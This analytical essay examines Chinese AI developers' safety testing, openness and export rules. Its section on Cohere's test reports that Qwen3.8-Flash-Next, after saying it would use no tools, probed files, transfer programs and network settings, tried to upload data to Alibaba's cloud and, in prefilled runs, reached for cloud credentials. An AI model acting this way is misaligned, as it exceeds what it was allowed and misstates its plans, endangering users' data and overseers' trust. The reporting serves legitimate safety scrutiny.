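For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, collected scores from two sets of tests run by Stanford University. The scores date from November 2025, and developers have since replaced most of these models, but the scores still allow a comparison across companies. The institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports how well models refuse requests that laws or company policies treat as harmful. Its *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) reports an average of five tests, which include refusing harmful requests, avoiding social bias and answering harmless questions that only sound dangerous. The highest possible score on each is 1.

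| Developer | HELM AIR | HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Alibaba | 0.79 | Not tested |
| Google | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Meta | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Z.ai | 0.55 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.40 | 0.84 |

DeepSeek's average score of 0.87 looks respectable because R1 did well on the easier tests. On HarmBench, which tests whether models resist harmful requests, R1 scored 0.47 and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.40.

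Alibaba and DeepSeek compete in the same market, but the gap between them on the first test is more than twice the gap between Alibaba and OpenAI. Competition that affects both companies cannot by itself explain that difference. Nationality cannot explain it either, since Alibaba beat Google and Meta, and xAI came last.

Small differences in this table mean little. Anzen Research found that K3's results could change several-fold depending on the host's filters and on how the testers handled the model's reasoning and described the situation.

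### Cohere's test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

On 26 October 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a security test. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* says this challenges the belief that a company's data cannot leave its premises if it runs an open model on its own servers.

Cohere asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8 to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, a task from a Microsoft test for AI security analysts. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it would use no tools. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, it then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, read the machine's network settings and tried to upload a short test string to storage on Alibaba's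 cloud. The upload failed because the test machine had no internet connection. When Cohere ran the task again, the model wrote a correct rule.

This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions. A service that handles 10 million actions a week could still have up to 100 attempts each week.

Such a rare fault is easy to miss. If it occurs once in 100,000 actions, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* actions is

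1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*

If a problem occurs about once in 100,000 actions, a test of 1,000 actions would have about a 1 percent chance of catching it, and a tester would need about 300,000 actions for a 95 percent chance. A developer that cut its testing from weeks to days would probably still find common problems, but it could easily miss one this rare, as could a developer that took its time.

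Cohere then looked for the cause by giving the model the start of its own command and having it complete the command hundreds of times. In 23 to 36 percent of the completions, the model tried to reach an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Constantin reports that Cohere considers this an attempt to steal credentials. These percentages do not measure how often the model does this in normal use, because Cohere supplied the start of a suspicious command.

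Cohere could not determine whether the upload was deliberate or a leftover from training. Researchers interviewed by TechCrunch thought it was more likely a leftover, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). This is plausible because, if Alibaba trained the model on tasks performed on its own cloud, the model may have learned to save files there. The test string in the upload would also have been of little use for spying.

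Alibaba gave no explanation at first. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reported that the company could not be reached outside business hours, and KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a German article from 27 October, said that Alibaba had not answered two other news outlets. By then people had downloaded the model more than three million times, and Alibaba could not make them switch to a corrected version even if it published one.

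A hospital that uses an open model only to summarise files faces little risk from this fault, because a model produces text and cannot upload anything unless other software carries out its commands. If the hospital lets the model run programs, it should block the model's internet access, as Cohere did.

Cohere sells its own models to governments and companies that want to control their AI systems, so it gains when customers distrust Qwen. This interest is a reason to read its interpretation with care, but it also gave Cohere a motive to test Qwen thoroughly. Competition led to more testing in this case, though only after Alibaba had released the weights.

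### The safety measures for Qwen4-Max

Three weeks after Cohere's report, Alibaba presented Qwen4-Max as a safer model. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026) emphasised the model's focus on defending against cyberattacks. According to Stan, Alibaba removed training data meant to improve attack skills but kept data about finding and fixing software flaws. It also added training to reduce the risk that the model would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

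Cohere's report probably did not prompt these changes. Alibaba opened the preview of Qwen4-Max only 16 days after the report, which left little time to change the training of such a large model. Removing data about attacks also would not reduce a model's tendency to save files to Alibaba's cloud.

Alibaba's measures to reduce its model's attacking skill may not work very well, because fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require finding it first. Comparing Qwen4-Max with Qwen3.8-Max on ExploitBench would show how much of that skill Alibaba removed and whether the model remained good at defence.

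Removing dangerous knowledge is most useful for open models, because users can easily undo refusals but would have to reteach the model any missing skills. Alibaba took this precaution with a model whose weights it kept closed. It may have wanted to protect hosted customers, or to use the same training data in the smaller Qwen4 models it planned to publish.

### Is competition to blame?

Competition shortens the time a model stays ahead, so a delay for testing takes up a larger share of that time. Moonshot replaced K3 after 99 days. If it had delayed the launch by two weeks for more tests, it would have lost 14 percent of K3's time as its best model. For a model that remained its developer's best for a year, the same delay would take up less than 4 percent. A developer that expects a rival to launch next week also risks losing much of the attention if it waits.

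It is much less clear whether Chinese developers gave up testing for this reason. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max 105 days apart, but the interval does not show how long it tested either one, since a company can test one model while training the next. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how many people worked on safety and how many days they had before each launch. With these records from a single developer, they could compare its launches when a rival was close behind with its launches when none was.

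American developers also release models quickly, but frequent releases do not prevent a company from publishing its safety tests. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and had reached Opus 4.8 by early July, and it publishes long safety reports with its main models.

The most direct evidence that competition shortens testing comes from the United States. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4, and linked the change to competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published the weights of Llama 4 that same month without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Meta was trying to catch up with its rivals, but it had enough money and computing power.

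Chinese developers have less money, but many safety tests are cheap. The governments had K3 attack the simulated network ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. At K3's full output price of $15 per million tokens, all ten attempts would have cost at most $15,000. Z.ai, which spent $317 million on research in half a year, could easily have afforded this. It might have found it harder to hire specialists who can design new tests and interpret the results, though ExploitBench is publicly available.

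Regulation is another possible explanation. According to Özcan and colleagues, China's 2023 rules on generative AI deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected dangerous abilities. A Chinese developer may therefore test a model extensively for forbidden content but hardly at all for its ability to attack a network. CAISI's tests would miss much of the work on forbidden content.

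Developers may also test for dangerous abilities without publishing the results. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 but did not publish detailed safety results until its *Nature* paper that September. The paper shows that DeepSeek could do such testing, but not that it finished before the release. DeepSeek's 2026 policy also lets it record its margin of safety internally. Rivals can use a poor published result against a company, so competition might reduce disclosure more than testing.

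Competition also gives developers less reason to hold a model back. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Common rules would reduce this problem, since a developer could delay a model without expecting its rivals to release theirs.

The growing practice of selling access to a model for a week or two before publishing its weights could help safety testing. The developer earns money during the delay, so testing costs it less than postponing the launch would. Moonshot did this with K3, and UK AISI and CAISI tested the model in the interval and published their findings four days before the weights appeared, although K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Had CAISI found something alarming, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, though it would have had to break a public promise to release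 them by 27 July. By contrast, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after Z.ai released the weights.

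## Does reputation hold firms to their promises?

In March 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, assured staff that the company would keep to its open-source strategy. Four weeks later Alibaba launched three closed models in three days, and publicly available figures show no clear sign that users left. Firms have so far kept narrower promises, such as Moonshot's to publish Kimi K3 by 27 July, perhaps partly because they fear for their reputation.

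Reputation can hold a firm to a promise only if users notice when the firm breaks it, care enough to act, and have an alternative to switch to. The firm also needs something to lose. Alibaba has more to lose than any other Chinese developer, because more people build on its models.

### What has openness earned?

The 41 percent figure for the Chinese share of a year's downloads comes from the spring report by Hugging Face (2026). Other ways of counting give higher figures. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) got more than 45 percent for 2025 by counting only downloads in the first year after a model's release. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, followed about 1,500 well-known language models and found that Chinese ones had 1.15 billion of the 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, or 56 percent.

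A download is a request for a model's files, made by a person or a program. If the hospital downloads K3 once and uses it to summarise 5,000 files a day for a year, that counts as one download. A programmer whose automatic tests fetch a small Qwen model 20 times a day adds 7,300 downloads over the same year. Neither has paid the developer. Small models dominate the totals because they are downloaded repeatedly in this way. By Lambert and Brand's count, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models of Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI together.

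Companies' own download totals need more caution. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). That is about 500 million a month, whereas Lambert and Brand counted 154 million for Qwen in February. Alibaba may have included other websites and other kinds of model, so its total is not comparable with the 418 million downloads Hugging Face counted for Google in 2026.

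Derivatives, the models that people make by adapting an existing one, are better evidence of commitment because making them takes work. In a report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen by August 2026, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Many derivatives probably have hardly any users, since about half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads.

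Openness has also won Alibaba some institutional users. AI Singapore, a national research programme, announced in November 2025 that it would replace Meta's Llama with Qwen as the base of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages. One adoption is weak evidence about the wider market, but it shows that a foreign public body was willing to build on a Chinese company's weights.

Scientists use Qwen widely. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million papers and separated those whose authors used a language model from those that only mentioned one. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single model family, 22 percent used Qwen and 44 percent used OpenAI's GPT. Qwen also appeared in 62 percent of papers that used several families. These counts measure influence in research, and they include laboratories that run Qwen on their own computers and pay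 Alibaba nothing.

### Lin Junyang leaves Qwen

Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and its best-known representative abroad, posted on X early on 4 March 2026, "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) reported that his departure rattled China's AI sector. Within hours the post had more than 5,000 likes and 700 comments, most of them thanking the Qwen team and the open-source community, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*. Yu Bowen, who ran the later stages of Qwen's training, left at the same time. Pan and Chen reported for Reuters that Lin was the third senior Qwen executive to leave that year.

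Some outsiders saw the resignation of Qwen's lead as a threat to open Qwen models. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* predicted that Alibaba would not switch to closed models immediately but would almost certainly invest less in open ones.

The reported reasons for Lin's departure mostly concerned how Alibaba ran the team. The company planned to split it into several units, which reduced what Lin managed, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026). It had also brought in a former Google researcher to lead the work Yu had been doing. But CnTechPost also reports that Alibaba was trying to work out how open release affected its sales of hosted access, so a disagreement about openness may have contributed.

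Wu assured staff in an email on 5 March that Alibaba would continue its open-source model strategy, according to the summary in *Alibaba committed to AI advancement amid leadership shake up* (Li, 2026). The Decoder's *Alibaba's chief AI developer quits, taking key team members with him* went further and reported a plan to "double down on open source".

On 2 April Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus without releasing its weights. According to OODA Loop's *Alibaba Unveils Third Closed-Source AI Model in Focus on Profit*, it was the company's third closed model in three days, after an image generator and Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, sound and images.

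Alibaba did not clearly break its word, because Wu had not named a model. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that Alibaba published smaller Qwen3.6 models the same month and said it would keep offering open models in "developer-friendly sizes". That is compatible with Wu's email, but few people who read it in March would have guessed that he meant only the smaller sizes.

### Do users notice?

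Missing weights are easy to notice. Stan's headline mentioned that they were missing on the day Qwen4-Max went on general sale. Developers had also noticed when Alibaba released its video model Wan 2.5 only as a hosted product, after releasing the weights for versions 2.1 and 2.2. Jordamøn reports that more than 100 developers supported a GitHub request for the Wan 2.5 weights. By April 2026, Alibaba had not released them and had also kept versions 2.6 and 2.7 closed.

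Observers find it harder to agree on whether a company breaks a promise when it withholds a model's weights. When Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus, one user on the programmers' forum Hacker News (2026) concluded that the company had decided to close its best models. Another replied that nothing had changed and listed earlier closed models, but the list included Qwen3.5-Plus, whose underlying model Alibaba had published. Jordamøn calls Qwen3-Max the first major closed release, although Qwen2.5-Max, released eight months earlier, was also closed. If a company's closest followers disagree about its past practice, it can change that practice without obviously breaking a promise.

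Moonshot avoids one possible complaint by calling K3 "open weight" rather than open source, as Willison noted. But careful wording may not prevent confusion among users. Lv's article explains the difference between the two terms but also calls DeepSeek's V4 Pro "open-source".

### Do they care?

Catherine Thorbecke wrote in a Taipei Times column that the spring closures worried developers because so many of them build on Qwen. She still thought Chinese companies were unlikely to give up openness altogether, and expected a mix of open and closed models.

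Worried users may still buy the closed model. In a Hacker News discussion that mfiguiere (2026) started in April, one user complained that a plan including the closed Qwen3.6-Plus was sold out every time they tried to subscribe over a week. Another liked MiniMax M2.5, which is open, but for its price and generous usage limits. These are only two anecdotes, but there is better evidence that many users do not choose a model for its openness.

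Dunivin estimated how likely papers from 2026 were to rely on each kind of model, after adjusting for research field and date.

| Authors' links to China | Chinese open-weight family | Other open-weight family |
|---|---|---|
| First or last author at a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No visible link | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Researchers in China use Llama and Mistral, which are also open, slightly less than other researchers do, which is evidence that they did not choose Qwen for its openness. Dunivin thinks that ability, price, language and institutional ties explain more of the choice, though the data do not include anyone's reasons. Jin and colleagues had found that researchers in the United States and China engaged with Chinese models at similar rates. Both findings could be true if many American papers test Qwen alongside other models, since the table covers only papers that used one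 model family.

Alibaba seems to consider how many people would care if it closed a model. It published Qwen3-Omni but kept Qwen3.5-Omni closed, and its cloud division cited the series' low downloads on Hugging Face as the reason, according to Digital Today, a Korean news site. If Alibaba applies the same reasoning elsewhere, it has a reason to keep its popular small models open. The same reasoning would do little to keep its flagships open, because few people have the computers to run them.

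### Can they leave?

Users of hosted models can leave within weeks. Lambert and Brand measured each developer's share of OpenRouter traffic to the ten most-used open models. Xiaomi's share rose from zero to 27 percent by January 2026, after it released MiMo-V2-Flash in December. DeepSeek's fell more slowly, from as much as 76 percent in June 2025 to 31 percent the following January.

Meta's share fell most sharply, from 37 percent in January 2025 to zero that August. Meta had kept its models open, but Llama 4 disappointed users and Chinese rivals released better models. So users do leave open developers, but in the best-documented case they left because of a weak model rather than a broken promise.

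Switching models is harder for someone who has adapted one, because they must repeat the training and testing. AI Singapore managed to move from Llama to Qwen, but a developer leaving Qwen might struggle to find as wide a choice of small models elsewhere. Qwen accounts for 44 percent of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* said that overtaking it in overall adoption in 2026 looked impossible.

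DeepSeek leads among the largest models (above 250 billion parameters), with 47 percent of downloads. Alibaba therefore tends to close the models for which users have good alternatives and keep open the ones many users depend on, which limits the damage to its reputation. Someone who wants an open flagship can use one from DeepSeek or Moonshot and still use a small Qwen model for everything else.

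### Did Alibaba lose developers?

Developers created about 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, according to the Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes. Developers did not leave en masse during those months, which included Lin's resignation and the closed releases of April and May.

A smaller loss is possible, since a fall from 210 derivatives a day to 180, or 14 percent, would still fit within the range. If derivatives of other models became more common in those months, Qwen's share would have shrunk even if its own number held steady. Most developers also adapt small models, which Alibaba kept publishing, so their continued use of Qwen in the spring is weak evidence of what they would do if Alibaba closed those too.

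The running totals cannot settle the matter. At 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, Qwen would have had 107,000 to 113,000 at the start of 2026, but Hugging Face had already reported more than 113,000 for mid-2025. Qwen is very unlikely to have stopped gaining derivatives for half a year, so the two counts probably follow different rules.

A loss would show up only slowly in downloads. No model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded by August, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). People were mostly downloading older models, whose weights remain available whatever Alibaba does with its next flagship. A loss would show up even later in scientific papers, because authors choose a model months before they publish.

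Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 5.3 percent in Hong Kong after Lin's departure, according to AIBars' *The Architect Behind Qwen Is Gone*. But markets were already nervous, and investors had reason to worry about losing a talented engineer even if they did not care whether Qwen was open.

It is too early to judge the reaction to Qwen4-Max, which had been on general sale for less than three weeks by 5 December.

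### Huawei after the Pangu affair

Huawei was accused of hiding that its Pangu model was derived from Qwen. It is unclear whether it lost users as a result. Lambert and Brand track 13 Chinese developers, but not Huawei, so their figures cannot show whether programmers avoided Pangu afterwards. Comparing downloads of Pangu models released before and after the accusation would help, though differences in model quality could also affect downloads.

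The evidence on staff is equally weak. Wang Yunhe left eight months after the accusation, possibly for unrelated reasons.

Specialists still take the accusation seriously, and researchers now use Pangu as a test case for detecting copied models, although Huawei denies the copying. This has hurt Huawei's reputation with them, but customers for its phones and network equipment have little reason to follow research on model fingerprints.

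### Desertion or forgiveness?

Recode China AI argues that competition discourages second-tier laboratories from closing their models, because a closed model is worth little while DeepSeek gives a comparable one away. It calls this perhaps the strongest check on a wider retreat from openness. The speed with which users switch models on OpenRouter supports the argument. But the argument concerns competition between products, so it would apply equally to a company that had never promised anything.

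The other view is that users forgive a company for closing its models. A closed successor doesn't take away the weights they already have, and they come back when the company next publishes something good. Hugging Face estimates that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Developers that stop improving their models tend to lose share quickly, but users' short memories also help a company that returns. After its closed releases in the spring, Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August, and people downloaded it more than three million times in two months.

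How long users stay away matters as much as how many leave. The invented conglomerate with popular small models would save $7.5 million a year by keeping its flagship closed. Its small models bring in $50 million of cloud sales a year at a 25 percent margin, or $12.5 million of profit. If a share *f* of those customers left in protest and stayed away for *T* years, closing the flagship for a year would cost more than it saved only if

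12.5 × *f* × *T* > 7.5

For example, more than 60 percent of the customers would have to stay away for a full year. If every customer left but a good new model brought them back after three months, the firm would lose only about $3.1 million.

Alibaba's users seem to have forgiven it, or perhaps they were indifferent, since many may never have felt wronged. A company that only develops AI, such as Moonshot, has less protection because it has no shopping business or large cloud to fall back on and still depends on investors' money.

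Moonshot's promise to release K3 was also much easier to check than Wu's email, because it named a model and a date. Moonshot kept it, and Alibaba kept its similar promise about Qwen3.8-Max. Both companies may have planned to publish anyway, so this does not prove that reputation made the difference. Because neither company broke its promise, the penalty for doing so is still unknown. Z.ai and MiniMax have kept more flexibility by announcing plans to publish GLM-5.4 and M4 without setting a date.

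## Does the state, rather than competition, decide what is released?

The Chinese government could stop any of the country's companies from publishing a model, but so far it seems to have left the decision to them. No published Chinese rule prohibited Alibaba from releasing the weights of Qwen4-Max when it put the model on general sale without them on 16 November 2026. Since October, companies had needed to register certain AI technologies with the government before exporting them, but DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly registered within a week, and Moonshot published a flagship model while the requirement was in force. The government may still have given some companies instructions in private.

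### Official support for open source

Chinese officials praised openness long before DeepSeek became famous, but the statements cited here do not specify whether developers should publish their models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 national AI plan. The five-year plan approved in March 2026 also promotes open source, but ChinaTalk points out that the passage has no connection to AI. Party outlets use the term even more loosely. One *People's Daily* commentary called China's whole path of development an "open-source" modernisation.

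On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never attended before, and called on his audience to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". The speech accompanied the launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, through which China hopes to win influence in developing countries (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*). Open models suit that purpose because poorer countries can download them immediately.

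Two days after Xi's speech, Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, so the speech might have prompted the promise, as might Kimi K3's launch. But Moonshot had already set a date for releasing K3's weights when Xi spoke, and Xi was repeating a nine-year-old phrase. Four months later, Alibaba kept its next flagship closed, although Xi had not withdrawn his endorsement.

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) lists several practical reasons for the Chinese government to like open models. Chinese chip makers can adapt their hardware to published weights, and the United States has no legal tool for stopping those weights from spreading. Ministries, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline on classified data, without depending on a supplier that could cut them off.

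These reasons explain why the government permits open release better than why a company chooses it. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that the company's flagship was closed in 2024 and that its leaders changed their minds because DeepSeek's R1 showed that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from hosted access. Li compared this to making a cake bigger before eating it. Officials had been praising open source for years by then, but Z.ai's leaders changed their minds only after a competitor succeeded with it.

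### How much money came with the praise?

ChinaTalk claimed in April 2026 that money to support open-source development had not materialised, although public money has reached the AI industry more broadly. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, and that the government subsidises customers who use models through APIs or buy model licences. Lawfare says cities also compete to reward AI companies, and mentions a 2026 Beijing programme of computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for computing power. According to Asia Society, local governments also offer office space, some computing power and access to city and provincial leaders, the last of which is often the most valuable.

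The electricity discount is small compared with the cost of renting chips. Suppose a chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and electricity costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip's electricity then costs 9 cents an hour, and halving that saves 4.5 cents on a chip that rents for $3 an hour. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. If each of the four used 1.5 kilowatts, the discount would save 18 cents an hour, or 6 percent of the $3 rent.

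None of these reports describes a subsidy that a developer gets only if it publishes its weights. Subsidising customers' hosted access could discourage publication. In the earlier illustration, a conglomerate facing an open rival published because it gained $25 million and lost $20 million, which was 40 percent of its $50 million profit from hosted access. If subsidies raised that profit to $65 million, publishing would cost the company $26 million, more than the $25 million it would gain, and it would keep its model closed.

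DeepSeek is the best counterexample to ChinaTalk's claim. Asia Society reports that the company is now partly state-owned and that its valuation depends partly on expected state support. But DeepSeek published its main models for years before it took outside money. It also reportedly raised $15 billion in October from two private companies, Tencent and the battery maker CATL (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Some other developers resist selling shares to the state because state ownership can put off foreign customers.

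ChinaTalk therefore seems to have been right about funding for openness itself, though it gave too little weight to the general help that AI companies receive. The total value of that help is unclear.

### Talks about keeping the best models at home

In the weeks before Xi's speech, the commerce ministry led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from 8 July. Two of Reuters' three anonymous sources said the discussion covered open models as well as closed ones. One source said officials also raised the possibility of making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and of restricting who may fund AI start-ups.

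The limits might apply only to future models, and the sources did not know whether or when they would take effect. Two weeks later, the *Financial Times* reported that the consultations were continuing, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). Officials were also asking whether to stop foreign manufacturers from producing advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

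Chinese legal scholars had proposed something stricter. At a round table held by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers of regulation. Developers would only have to notify the authorities about basic open-source technology. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Developers would generally not publish core technology that affected national security. Cheung and Wang report that by late July a commentary account linked to CCTV, the state broadcaster, was explaining similar ideas to the public.

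The talks did not stop companies from publishing model weights. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights two weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Both companies had attended the talks, so they knew better than outsiders what officials were considering.

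### The October proposal

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports. Companies may not export technologies that the catalogue prohibits, and need a licence for those it restricts. They can export other technologies without a licence but must register the contract (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*).

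The proposal would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. According to the CCTV-linked account, whose post Stan summarises, it would also ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data". The account gave three thresholds for large models: more than 2 trillion parameters, more than 10^26 operations of training compute, or a place among the world's ten most capable models.

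The parameter threshold would cover Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, and both Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max, with 2.4 trillion. The compute threshold is harder to reach. A common estimate of the computation needed for the main stage of training is

6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Qwen3.8-Max uses about 95 billion parameters per token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Luong gives for Qwen3-Max, training would have taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, or a fifth of the threshold. A developer could therefore avoid both numerical limits by building a somewhat smaller model, unless that model was good enough to rank in the top ten.

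The rules would treat a restricted model differently depending on how it is supplied. The table is based on the ministry's explanations in Xinhua's report and in a published interview with the ministry's spokesperson.

| How a foreign customer gets a restricted model | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| From weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
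| From newly published weights | Export, with automatic licensing |
| From the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, automatic licensing possible |
| Installed on the customer's own computers | Export, licence required |

This is much milder than Chen's scheme. The spokesperson said that the policy was meant to encourage open source and that companies could usually export as soon as they had reported. A German manufacturer that wants to run a Chinese model on its own machines would find an open model simpler than a closed one, because the closed model's developer would need a licence to install it there. Hosted access would be simpler still for the developer, who would need no export permission.

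The ministry's explanations do not make clear whether a general model that is very good at hacking would count as technology for finding software flaws or writing malicious code or, if it did, whether an automatic licence would be available.

### Was a rule in force when Qwen4-Max stayed closed?

On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the catalogue's export controls as proposed. Public consultation ended on 15 November, the day before Qwen4-Max went on general sale, and the ministries do not seem to have issued a final version by early December.

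The registration requirement took effect immediately, however. MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires a company to register before it exports any of the listed technologies, including by licensing them for use abroad. The company has to name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value, which suits a contract with one customer better than a file that anyone can download.

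Open releases still seem to require registration. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, the CCTV-linked account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately confirmed this. If the report is right, registration would have delayed Alibaba by days, and Alibaba had a month between the announcement and the general sale of Qwen4-Max.

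Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and had published its weights by 5 November. This release is the closest comparison for Alibaba's decision, because the two companies faced the same national rule within two weeks of each other and made opposite choices.

Alibaba may still have wanted to see the final catalogue before making an open release it could not undo. But the proposal also gave it a reason to release early if it feared stricter final rules, because technology that was already public would fall outside the controls.

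### Openness and control

Webster argued in August that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Some observers took Xi's remark about open source as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster points out that openness was the first of four views Xi offered on AI. The second called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Xi also warned about loss of control. In 2014 he had said that security and development depend on each other, and China's rules on generative AI give them equal emphasis.

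The October proposal fits this reading well because it combines automatic licences for open release with bans on the most dangerous technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters story, suggests that excluding hosted access could let Chinese developers keep expanding abroad while the government gains more oversight of sensitive transfers.

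Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because they could have stopped the companies from releasing them. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might change officials' minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. Similarly, Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China could come to judge its strongest models too dangerous to release, especially openly.

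That threat may be closer than it was in August. In tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, the American model that had alarmed Chinese officials. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because hardly anyone has enough computing power to threaten national security with them. But at the chip rental price assumed earlier, running K3 would cost less than $1,000 a day, which a criminal group could easily afford. The engineer is right about large campaigns, which would cost far more.

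### The campaign against ruinous competition

The government might also affect openness by limiting price wars. Chinese officials use the word "involution" (*neijuan*) for competition in which companies keep cutting prices and working harder until nobody makes a profit. Their campaign against it has focused on industries such as solar panels, electric cars and food delivery. The Pricing Law already forbids selling below cost to drive out competitors, and in 2025 the government published draft amendments with clearer tests for it. A revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, bars online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost.

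Regulators do not seem to have brought a public case under these rules against an AI developer over the price of its models. The rule on platforms applies poorly to developers, since they set their own prices. At the Shanghai conference, participants told Asia Society's visitors that robot makers were in an involution phase, and the government signalled that it was willing to make Chinese exporters compete less aggressively abroad. Neither remark was about language model prices.

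Enforcing a ban on below-cost sales against AI developers would require a definition of cost. Z.ai and MiniMax both charge more than it costs to provide their services, but far too little to cover their research as well. Counting research as a cost would make most of the industry's prices illegal, while leaving it out would mean the ban affected few companies.

A minimum price would also be hard to combine with open weights. If regulators made Moonshot charge more for K3, an American host with the same weights could keep its price and win Moonshot's foreign customers. Moonshot would then lose more by publishing its weights, so a rule meant to protect developers from one another could give them a reason to close their models. This is perhaps one argument against regulating these prices.

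### Same rules, different choices

Developers under the same national rules have made different choices about what to release, even among the three companies that Reuters named as attending the ministry's meetings. We would expect their choices to be similar if national policy decided them.

| Developer | Named as attending the talks | Flagships since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Qwen3.8-Max open, Qwen4-Max closed |
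| Z.ai | Yes | GLM-5.3 open, GLM-5.4 due to open |
| ByteDance | Yes | Doubao closed |
| DeepSeek | No | V4 Pro and V4.1-Flash open |
| Moonshot | No | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro open |
| MiniMax | No | M4 due to open |

The timing of releases does not fit a policy explanation either. Alibaba launched three closed models within weeks of the five-year plan's endorsement of open source, then released a flagship model openly shortly after officials had discussed restricting such releases. Chinese companies can publish their best models because the government permits it, but that permission does not explain which companies do so.

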